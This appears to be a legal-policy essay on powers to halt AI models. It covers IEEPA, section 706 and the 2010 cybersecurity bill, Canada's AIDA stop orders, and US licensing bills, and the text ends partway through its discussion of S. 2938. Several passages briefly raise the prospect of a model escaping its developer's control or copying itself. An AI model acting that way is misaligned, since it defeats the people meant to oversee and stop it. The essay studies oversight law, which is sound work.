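Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to limit the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which presidents had been using in peacetime. President Nixon, for example, used it in 1971 to put a 10 per cent duty on imports. The new law works in steps, each of which limits whom the president can use it against.

The president may use the economic powers only to deal with a threat for which he has declared a national emergency under the 1976 Act. It must be an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States, and its source must be wholly or in substantial part outside the country.

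The declaration gives the president control over transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". He can investigate, regulate, block or prohibit them, and can compel people to carry out a transaction. His orders apply to people and property under American jurisdiction, so an American bank holding a foreigner's money must obey them. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, which the Treasury adjusts for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to 20 years.

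Since 1988, Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as books and films. It later widened this exemption to cover every format and means of transmission.

Two presidents have extended the law to AI. On the last full day of his first term, in January 2021, Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. The department could also ban or restrict accounts held by people who used them for hacking, or accounts in countries that did. Trump relied on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in April 2015. Trump had renewed it, including in the March 2019 notice cited in *Building Cyber Walls* (2021). In 2023 President Biden added a requirement to report foreigners who rent American computers to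 train large models that could help with hacking. The department proposed rules for both in January 2024 but had not finished them when Biden left office.

Biden used IEEPA again in August 2023, declaring a new emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies. He told the Treasury to control American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. The Treasury's final rule took effect in January 2025. It bars Americans from investing in a Chinese developer's model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must report deals involving smaller models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Congress gave the investment programme its own statutory basis in December 2025.

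Both orders apply to transactions involving a foreigner, and neither lets officials tell an American company to stop training its own model on its own machines.

### Could a president stop a training run at home?

Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware is training a model in a Texas data centre, and officials believe the finished model could help people attack power grids. The president wants to halt the work but has no AI statute to use, so he turns to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

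The president would probably meet the requirement of a foreign threat, since foreign spies might steal the model or foreign hackers might use it, and judges have usually deferred to presidents on whether an emergency exists. But his case would be much weaker if the fear were that the model might escape its developer's control, because the source of that danger would be in Texas.

The foreign-interest requirement is harder to meet. Courts have interpreted "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets because the charity held them for the benefit of foreigners, even though it legally owned them under American law. Government lawyers could point to a developer's foreign shareholders and its contracts with foreign customers. But shareholders do not ordinarily own a company's property. Nearly every large American company has foreign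 shareholders, so if owning a few shares counted as an interest in the company's computers, the president could use IEEPA to run most of the American economy. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

The president would have a stronger legal basis for acting against the foreign parts of the business. He could probably block a Gulf investment fund's next payment, forbid the company to rent computers abroad, or restrict some dealings with foreign customers. Those measures might slow a developer that was short of money, but they would not stop a computing job already running in Texas.

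The president could also try to act before proving anything. Since 2001, IEEPA has let officials block property while they investigate whether they have grounds for a lasting order. This resembles a provisional order, a short emergency order based on a preliminary determination, except that Congress set no time limit. In February 2006, the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, on suspicion that it was funding Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the government had violated the charity's constitutional rights, but the case did not settle until November 2011. An AI company would have more money for lawyers, but if officials froze its servers at the start of an investigation, it could lose its lead before a judge ruled.

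The exemption for informational materials would matter less for training a model than for releasing it, because training involves no import or export. Letting foreigners download the finished model is an export, and the developer could argue that a file of model parameters is informational material like any other. No court seems to have settled the point. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's IEEPA restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because the government was indirectly regulating the exchange of such material. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024 to force a sale or ban. The exemption is weaker for anything under export controls imposed by other laws, so the government would have a better argument if it had already placed the model under such controls.

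### What the 2026 tariff ruling adds

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court made a domestic order riskier by ruling six to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used the law in February 2025 to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs, and in April to add tariffs of at least 10 per cent on nearly all trading partners over the trade deficit. No president had used it for tariffs before.

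Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, and "regulate" is one of nine verbs in the relevant clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), Roberts reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax", that none of the other eight verbs lets a president raise revenue, and that when Congress delegates the power to tax, it does so separately and explicitly.

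A president who wanted to stop a training run could rely on the word "prohibit" in the statute and would not need a broad reading of "regulate". In that respect the ruling leaves him no worse off. The harder problem for him would be that the majority described the statute's verbs as covering sanctions on foreigners and control over "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Government lawyers would reply that frontier developers fit that description because they sell worldwide. The developer would answer that selling abroad does not make its training run foreign commerce.

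Six justices agreed on the result but differed on part of the reasoning. Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which officials need clear permission from Congress for a step of vast economic or political importance. He gave weight to the fact that no president had claimed the tariff power between 1977 and 2025. A developer could make the same argument, since no president appears to have used IEEPA to halt domestic research either. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Jackson added that committee reports from the 1970s showed Congress intended the law to be used to freeze and control foreign property.

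Kavanaugh, joined by Alito and Thomas, dissented, arguing that IEEPA authorised tariffs clearly enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine. No majority therefore supports applying the doctrine to IEEPA, and a case about AI would probably depend on whether the foreign interest was real. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, expects the decision to affect delegated powers well beyond trade, but considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

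The president would also get less help from *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the 1981 case in which the Court upheld President Carter's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran even though IEEPA did not authorise it. The justices inferred from the statute that Congress accepted broad executive action of that kind, but in 2026 the majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow".

IEEPA probably does not let a president stop purely domestic training, but he might still stop it for a while. Lower courts ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in 2025 but paused those rulings during the appeals, and the government kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided. The first tariffs lasted about a year. An importer can ask for a refund, but a developer cannot recover a year in which its competitors kept training. If the president wanted a power with no foreign-interest test, he would need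 another law, most obviously the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply.

### Section 706 and the gap it left

Congress gave presidents the power to shut down communications long before the internet existed. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, as Congress expanded it during the Second World War, a president who proclaims a state or threat of war can close any facility for "wire communication" or put it under government control. *Myth v Reality* (2011), a defense of the bill, points out that the president need not notify Congress in advance. The power can last for up to six months after the war or threat has ended. A separate rule for radio requires only a proclaimed national emergency. The government must pay owners for what it uses.

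The 2024 Senate report dates the last use of these powers to President Wilson in the First World War, but President Roosevelt also invoked the radio power three days after Pearl Harbor. Nobody has used section 706 on the internet. The definition of wire communication covers signals sent by wire or cable and the equipment and services that carry them, so it could plausibly include an internet provider.

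By 2010 officials were unsure what else they could do in a cyberattack. That February, former officials simulated a massive attack on the United States in an exercise called Cyber ShockWave. Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general playing the attorney general, complained several times that no settled law established what the president could order private companies to do. In Senate testimony that June, Philip Reitinger, a senior Homeland Security official, suggested that the government might rely on section 706 and other laws he did not name.

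The senators considered section 706 too blunt for the job. In *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs accepted that a president could take over a network or shut it down, but doubted that he could order something milder, such as blocking one piece of malicious code. He probably could not instruct an electricity company at all, because it is not in the communications business.

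### What the 2010 bill allowed

Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced S. 3480 on 10 June 2010. The bill would have applied only to "covered critical infrastructure", meaning systems whose disruption could cause a national or regional catastrophe. The Homeland Security Department defined a catastrophe by a combination of factors, including more than 2,500 prompt deaths and more than $25 billion in first-year economic damage. Owners could have appealed the department's decision to list a system.

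Section 249 of the U.S. Senate's *S. 3480* (2010) would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency" if someone was exploiting, or about to exploit, a weakness in a way that threatened the reliable operation of a listed system. The president had to name the systems affected and report to Congress before any orders went out, or as soon as possible afterwards if there was no time. The director of a new cybersecurity centre would then issue the orders, and owners had to comply immediately. Owners could propose a different measure, but the director had to agree that it would work at least as well.

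The sponsors limited those orders to the least disruptive means feasible. Officials could not take control of a company's system, demand information without other legal authority, or conduct new surveillance. They could restrict communications merely passing through a company's network only if nothing else would keep the system running.

Any measure would have lapsed after 30 days unless the director justified it in writing and the president reaffirmed the emergency. The committee's report put the limit without congressional approval at 120 days, but the bill's wording seems to allow 150, counting the first 30 days, one 30-day extension, and up to three more. To continue a measure beyond that, Congress would have had to pass a joint resolution, which could have approved up to 120 more days. The resolution would have skipped committee, and senators could have debated it for no more than ten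 hours.

The approval rule in S. 3480 would have been a much stronger legislative check than the National Emergencies Act provides. After *Chadha*, Congress needs a two-thirds vote to stop an ordinary emergency against the president's wishes. Under S. 3480, either chamber could have stopped the orders by declining to approve them. Senators added the rule in committee two weeks after the bill's introduction, which suggests that criticism had already had some effect.

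The bill also addressed who pays when an emergency order causes harm, a question that an AI shutdown would raise. Most people could not sue a company over the direct consequences of following an order in good faith. Someone who suffered serious injury or lost a home still could, and the government would defend the company and cover its liability. A developer told to cut off a model that hospitals or banks depend on would want similar protection.

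### The "kill switch" campaign

Critics began attacking the bill the day it was introduced. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) quoted an industry group's worry about "the potential for absolute power". The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, was concerned that the bill included authority to shut down or limit traffic on private systems. An earlier bill from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe had already proposed letting the government order the disconnection of particular networks or websites.

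Lieberman replied, in remarks published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, that critics were being alarmist. He argued that if a kill switch was technically possible, section 706 had already given the president one. That was a fair legal point but a poor way to reassure people, because it drew attention to an existing sweeping power that his bill would have left in place while adding another. On 20 June he made things worse by saying on CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that America needed to be able to do so too.

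The critics were partly right about the text of S. 3480. Officials could have restricted ordinary people's traffic as a last resort, and the director would have decided when a last resort was needed. The bill would not have let officials switch off the whole internet or run anyone's network.

Formal debate in Congress was short, and most of the argument took place in the press and online. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held one hearing on the bill, on 15 June, with five witnesses: Reitinger; the chair of an intelligence industry association; a cybersecurity trainer; and executives from the electricity company Exelon and the telephone company Verizon. No civil liberties group testified. Nine days later the committee approved the bill by voice vote with nine senators present, so there is no record of how any of them voted on the emergency power.

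The committee published its report on 15 December, only a week before the Senate finished for the year, and the bill died without a vote in either chamber. In late January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests, which gave American critics an example of what they feared. In February the three senators introduced a new version, renamed the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, which expressly denied any official the authority to shut down the internet, but it never reached a vote either.

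The kill-switch label probably doomed the emergency power, but it was not the only reason the legislation failed. Senators had dropped the power by the time they brought a broad cybersecurity bill to the floor in 2012. That August, supporters got only 52 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, mainly because business groups and most Republicans opposed the bill's security standards. An earlier bill with both a shutdown power and new duties for industry had given civil libertarians and companies separate reasons to oppose it.

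Public pressure thus defeated the narrower power but left the broader one, section 706, in place. Section 706 would be a poor tool against a dangerous model. A president could use it to cut the connections between a model and its users, but he would have to proclaim at least a threat of war before closing wired connections. A data centre used only for training is hard to describe as a facility for communication, and closing an internet provider would also disconnect everyone else who relied on it. Senator Paul's 2024 bill would have repealed the power to close wire and radio facilities, but it lapsed.

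## Canada's ministerial order to stop an AI system, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 the Canadian government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Section 17 would have let a minister order a company to stop using an AI system or stop offering it to others. This power was designed for AI, whereas an American president who wanted to halt a dangerous model under IEEPA or the Communications Act would have to rely on a broad reading of a law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

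François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. It was the last of three acts in Bill C-27. The other two would have rewritten the privacy rules for businesses and set up a tribunal for privacy appeals. The bill died in January 2025 without a final vote.

### What the minister had to believe

According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the original text let the minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system to stop using it or making it available for use. The minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm", but didn't need a court ruling, a hearing or a completed investigation first. Canadian courts take "reasonable grounds to believe" to mean more than a suspicion but less than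 proof that something is probably true.

AIDA's definition of harm included physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, and financial loss. The word "serious" applied to the risk rather than the harm, so the harm had no minimum severity. Under a literal reading, a system that was almost certain to cost someone a little money the next day could have met the test. A model with a small chance of helping someone kill thousands of people the next year might have failed it because that harm was not imminent.

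The order could apply to anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran the system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. AIDA exempted government institutions, as well as products and services controlled by the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

Under section 17, the Canadian minister could give only one kind of order but had broad discretion over when to give it. The American power over the electricity grid is nearly the reverse, since it applies only in narrow circumstances but lets officials order almost anything.

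### Evidence and enforcement

The minister would have depended heavily on companies for his evidence. A company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to tell him as soon as feasible if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm", a term the government would define later. He could have demanded the company's records. If he had reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the act's rules, he could have ordered it to conduct an audit or pay an independent auditor to do so. He could then have ordered it to fix whatever the audit found. None of these powers would have let government staff test a system themselves.

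To enforce a stop order, the minister could have filed a certified copy in the Federal Court, where it would have taken effect as an order of that court. A company that ignored it would have risked punishment for contempt.

AIDA's main fines, up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater, did not cover disobeying a stop order. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), a clause-by-clause text compiled for a Toronto law firm, lists the grounds for those fines as breaches of sections 6 to 12, obstruction and false information. Cabinet could have added administrative penalties by regulation. A separate crime, punishable by up to five years less a day in prison, covered anyone who recklessly released a system likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then happened. A company that had already received a stop order would have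 struggled to claim ignorance.

The same bill gave businesses a better route of appeal over privacy than over AI. A company could appeal an order from the Privacy Commissioner to the new tribunal. The tribunal had no jurisdiction over AIDA, so a company ordered under that act to shut down its main product would have had to ask the Federal Court for judicial review.

### What the bill left open

In 2022, readers of the bill could not tell which systems the minister would be able to stop, because cabinet was to define "high-impact" by regulation after Parliament had voted. Section 17 would apply to nothing until cabinet did so. In March 2023 the industry department tried to reassure people with an explanatory "companion document". The department expected the regulations no earlier than 2025 (Hemmadi (2023), *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules*) and proposed to spend the first years on guidance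 and education (Fasken (2023), *A roadmap for AI regulation in Canada*). The lawyer Barry Sookman thought the document did not answer the complaint that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill" (Sookman (2023), *AIDA companion document overview and questions*).

The order also would have had no time limit, so the minister would not have had to renew it, and AIDA set out no procedure for lifting it once a company had fixed the problem. By contrast, the emergency orders in the 2010 American cybersecurity bill would have lapsed after 30 days unless officials justified keeping them.

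AIDA did not require the minister to tell Parliament that he had issued a stop order. An oddity in the drafting would probably still have let Parliament's joint committee on regulations examine one, but only after the company had received it. The act declared that the minister's other orders were not "statutory instruments", the legal category that includes regulations, but it did not say this about stop orders. It exempted stop orders only from legal examination beforehand and from the rule that a regulation takes effect when officials register it.

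The minister who held this power was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The act let him appoint an AI and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would be an official in his department with only the powers he chose to delegate. Blakes' *Federal government proposes new law* contrasts this with the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government and answers to Parliament. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* states that the framework's purpose is to "guide AI innovation in a positive direction". A minister with both roles might hesitate to shut down a Canadian company's best product, or act more quickly against its foreign rivals.

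### Whether it reached a model in training

A section 17 order probably could not have stopped a training run. The minister had to base the order on a belief about the use of a system, and he could only forbid using the system or making it available. Developing a system was a regulated activity under the original act, so he could have demanded records about an unfinished high-impact model. He could arguably also have stopped staff from running the model for their own work, since that is a kind of use.

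The minister might also have been able to pause training indirectly. After an audit, he could have ordered "any measure" to address what the auditor had found, which could have included a pause in development. But he needed reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the rules before he could order the audit, and training would have continued while he waited for the result.

AIDA originally defined an AI system as one that processes "data related to human activities". That definition might also have excluded models trained only on genetic sequences from viruses, which are among the more worrying kinds of model.

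### The November 2023 amendments

Champagne sent the parliamentary committee studying the bill a large set of amendments on 28 November 2023. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), wrote a guide to go with them. The main changes to the stop power, as ISED (2023) set them out, were these:

| | June 2022 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-impact systems, which cabinet would define later | High-impact systems in seven listed classes of use, and general-purpose systems |
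| What the minister must reasonably believe exists | A serious risk of imminent harm | A risk of imminent and serious harm |
| What he can order | Stop using the system or making it available | Stop making it available or stop its operations |
| Stop order after an audit | None expressly provided | Yes, if the company cannot be brought into compliance |
| Who investigates | The minister, through company records and audits | The commissioner, who can enter premises and test systems |
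| Time limit on the order | None | None |

Adding general-purpose systems mattered most for frontier models. The seven listed classes covered hiring, access to services, biometrics, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. None concerned hacking or weapons, so the list alone would have covered a chatbot that could help with either only if its developer intended it for a listed use. Cabinet could have added classes by regulation after considering their likely effects on society and individuals. The new definition of an AI system also dropped the reference to human activities.

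Moving the word "serious" from the risk to the harm made the trigger more sensible. The minister could no longer act over a trivial loss, but could act on a less likely danger if the harm would be serious. The minister still had to show that the harm was imminent, which would be difficult if the only evidence was a worrying test result.

The amendments made it harder to argue that the law covered training. A new section 5.1 limited this part of the act to systems and models made available in international or interprovincial trade, and to the operation of systems used in that trade. ISED said companies would not have to show compliance during research and development, and presented this as aligning AIDA with the European Union's AI Act. A developer using an unreleased model to write software that it sold abroad might still have been covered, but it would have had a good argument that it wasn't.

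Companies also gained a duty to stop a system themselves. If a general-purpose system had caused serious harm, or its safeguards against serious harm were not working, whoever ran it had to cease operations until better safeguards were in place. The company then had to report to the commissioner and give notice when it restarted the system, but it did not need permission. Because this duty was in section 8.2, a company that ignored it faced the C$10 million fine, while ignoring the minister's order still did not carry that fine. The commissioner's new audit power had a similar gap, because it covered suspected breaches of several kinds of order but not of an order under section 17.

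ISED acknowledged complaints that the minister had too much power and a conflict of interest. In response, it proposed giving the investigative work to the commissioner, who could refuse a ministerial request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. This would have made the evidence more independent, but the commissioner would have remained inside the department, and only the minister could have issued stop orders.

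### How much debate it received

Champagne said little about stopping AI systems when he opened the main debate in the House of Commons on 4 November 2022. He listed requests for information, audits, measures to reduce risk and the sharing of information with other regulators as enforcement powers, but not the stop order (openparliament.ca, 2022). The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022) is a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights. Its discussion of whether AIDA might limit free expression did not single out the stop order, although an order to shut down a chatbot would restrict expression more directly than almost anything else in the act.

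MPs voted on AIDA separately from the privacy provisions, after the Speaker ruled that the bill covered two subjects. Both halves passed their second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, on 24 April 2023. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) gives the results as 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. These votes are better evidence of support than the American votes on the grid power, which Congress passed as part of a transport bill, but MPs never voted on section 17 itself.

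The Commons industry committee then held 34 meetings on the bill between September 2023 and September 2024. Ten took place before MPs had the text of the AI amendments, although the committee had agreed to wait for it and spent much of that time on privacy. The early witnesses included officials such as Mark Schaan (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 089*, 2023). In December 2023, Alexandre Shee, an executive at an AI company, told members to pass the act but to amend it much further, for example by requiring companies to disclose how they collect and label their data (openparliament.ca). In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist and a leading voice on AI risk, urged them to pass it quickly. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also testified that month.

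Critics, including Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, objected that the government had introduced AIDA without public consultation. The privacy provisions largely repeated a failed bill from 2020, but the AI act had no earlier version for people to comment on. Champagne replied that his department had held more than 300 meetings about the bill, and officials promised to consult again before writing the regulations.

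His reply was partly fair. The amendments showed that people outside government had influenced the text. But those meetings took place after the bill was introduced, and they were with companies and organisations that could get a meeting with a department, not with the general public. The promised consultation on regulations would also have come after MPs had approved the power.

### Prorogation and what came after

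In April 2024 the committee began going through the bill clause by clause, starting with privacy. AIDA was clause 39, which members had not reached when they last met on the bill, on 26 September 2024.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended the session and, with it, all unfinished government bills, including C-27, which had been before Parliament for almost 31 months.

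Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, won an election that April and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon soon signalled that the government would put less weight on regulation and more on economic benefits. In a July 2026 interview with Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, he was still arguing for wider adoption and called AI a foundational technology.

The government returned to regulation in June 2026 with two narrower bills. Bill C-34 would ban children under 16 from many social media platforms and require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", including by having procedures for users who talk about suicide or violence. Bill C-36 was the government's third attempt to reform privacy law. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce both. It could issue binding orders and, under the privacy bill, fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue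 (CityNews' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026)). Officials expected the commission to take 18 months to set up (CityNews' *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026)).

Neither bill appears to replace section 17. They would regulate what chatbots tell people and how companies handle personal data, whereas a stop order for a frontier model would have to address what the model can do. In Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called C-34 an important first step, provided the government gets the details right.

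Solomon put more emphasis on safety in his public statements that autumn. In September he described Canada as "advocating alongside our partners" on the subject (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). By November he was expressing concern about the "frontier of AI" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

If the minister decided that a particular model had to be switched off, the government would probably have to consider the Emergencies Act of 1988. Cabinet can use that law only for a national emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with, and Parliament can revoke the declaration. Cabinet last invoked it in February 2022, against protests by truck drivers, and a Federal Court judge ruled two years later that the invocation had not met the legal test.

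## Licensing bills and California's shutdown requirement, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked witnesses at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing what rules they would write for AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, first suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. This was a stronger control than anything in Canada's AIDA, which MPs had approved in principle three weeks earlier. Altman also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, and independent audits.

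Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, also favoured a new agency. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules for particular uses of AI. The senators were not considering a bill, so nobody had to specify the exact licensing threshold or how quickly the agency could act.

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework on 8 September. The text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* first proposes that an independent body license companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models". Companies would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that officials would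 first have to define the key elements of what they were licensing.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Two years later, he and Hawley introduced a bill on testing frontier models, but it did not include the licences.

### How a licence works as a stop power

Under AIDA, Canada's minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a system posed a danger before stopping it. A licensing agency can keep work from starting without finding any danger, because the work is illegal until the agency approves it. The developer has to produce the evidence and has to wait if officials do nothing.

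The agency can also stop approved work by suspending the permit. American administrative law normally requires it to give the holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem first. It can skip that step if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A licensing law therefore gives the agency an emergency power even if the text does not call it one.

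Aviation regulators can act within a day. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 Boeing 737-9s until their operators had inspected them. The agency needed no presidential declaration or vote in Congress, and neither did nuclear regulators when they closed Peach Bottom in 1987.

Licensing requires every developer above the threshold to apply, including those whose models are harmless, a burden that a dormant emergency power avoids. A slow licensing agency can also delay an industry without deciding that anything is dangerous.

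### Three federal texts

Three detailed federal texts followed the 2023 framework. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 19 December 2024. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. The later texts gave officials progressively less power to stop an AI model.

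| | Model bill, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 | S. 2938, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation at which duties start | 10²⁴ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| What the developer must do | Register and test monthly; for riskier systems, get separate permits for hardware, training, holding the model's parameters and deployment | Run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results before deployment | Join a federal testing programme and hand over requested material before deployment |
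| Main deadline for officials | 60 days to decide on a permit | 90 days to finish a review | 90 days from enactment to set up the programme |
| Who can stop a model | Permit judges, the agency's head and the President | An Under Secretary of Commerce, before deployment | Nobody, on the strength of test results |
| Penalties | 10 to 25 years in prison for the worst offences | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |

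### The model bill's emergency chapter

In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the model bill section by section. The bill would create a new agency to sort AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers of medium-concern systems would have to test them every month during training. If a system scored 80 per cent on any one of a set of specified benchmarks, its developer would have to stop training and report to the agency. This would not require an official to make a finding first, so it could work even if the agency was short of staff or reluctant to act.

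Above that level, a panel of three randomly chosen officials would rule on each permit application. A developer that lost could appeal to a board and then to a court. Because training required its own permit, the agency could stop a model from being trained at all, which neither of the later Senate bills would have allowed.

The emergency chapter added to these powers. As Mowshowitz describes it, the President could declare an emergency of up to a year over a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize models, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium on frontier work. It could also take other steps consistent with the act that the agency's head thought necessary against an "imminent major security risk". Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take steps within their power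 to comply would commit a felony.

The agency's head could also act before the President did, though critics and drafters disagreed about how long he could do so. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, claiming that the agency's head could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that these powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Both accounts could be accurate if six months was the maximum and two months the deadline for the President to approve, but neither man described the powers that way.

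Even two months is long compared with the week or two that Bruce Ackerman would let an executive act alone. The one-year limit on a presidential emergency is stricter than the National Emergencies Act, which lets a president renew his own declaration indefinitely.

Chilson also quoted clauses on removing people from buildings and on "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment". He warned that officials could destroy hardware and software. The Center for AI Policy said its revised model bill, published in April 2025, kept emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties. The center's *Model Legislation* (2025) also based permits on independent private audits, which would have left government staff with less to judge.

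Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, so the objection has some force against a ban on publishing a model's parameters. It is weaker against an order to stop a training run, because nobody outside the company can see or hear the run.

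Mowshowitz, who broadly supported the bill, asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat. He thought asking Congress for a law would be hopeless. But he disliked some of the drafting, and wanted to remove a clause that would have let the agency reissue a rule Congress had rejected if the agency changed a single important threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. The clause would have weakened Congress's control over the agency in ordinary times as well as in an emergency.

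### S. 5616 and the gap before release

Romney's group of senators had published an outline the previous April. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* describes it as a plan for federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment. The senators' bill gave officials the power to stop only deployment.

S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a new Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results, which the Under Secretary could review. If the Under Secretary found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, he could prohibit deployment with no expiry date, but would have to explain the decision. The developer could then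 request a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that lost the first review and tried both remedies in turn could spend 270 days in the process.

The bill defined deployment as giving people access to a model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore have trained a prohibited model further and used it internally without breaking the prohibition, though it would still have had to follow the bill's security standards.

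The bill also did not expressly require a developer to hold back a model while the Under Secretary was reviewing it, although deploying a model he had prohibited would have been a crime. The Commerce Department could probably have closed this gap by regulation. Otherwise, a developer could have published its model's parameters on day 30 of a 90-day review, and a prohibition on day 90 would have come too late.

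The bill barred the Under Secretary from requiring the pre-release evaluation to test for anything beyond the five listed risks. A model's attempt to escape its developer's control would have been grounds for a prohibition only if officials could describe it as a cyber risk. The bill was therefore narrower than MacKenzie suggested in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, which welcomed it as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

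Another clause would have required owners to report any data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, so that officials knew where large training runs were possible. At full speed, a centre with that minimum capacity would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training jobs often achieve about 40 per cent of the maximum speed, so they would take about a month. Officials could have used the reports to identify whom to contact, but the bill did not let them order a halt.

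### S. 2938 and testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal put their testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already handle classified work on nuclear weapons. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the programme would have been mandatory for any developer above the threshold. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the fine for not complying as at least $1 million a day, whereas $1 million a day was the maximum in S. 5616.

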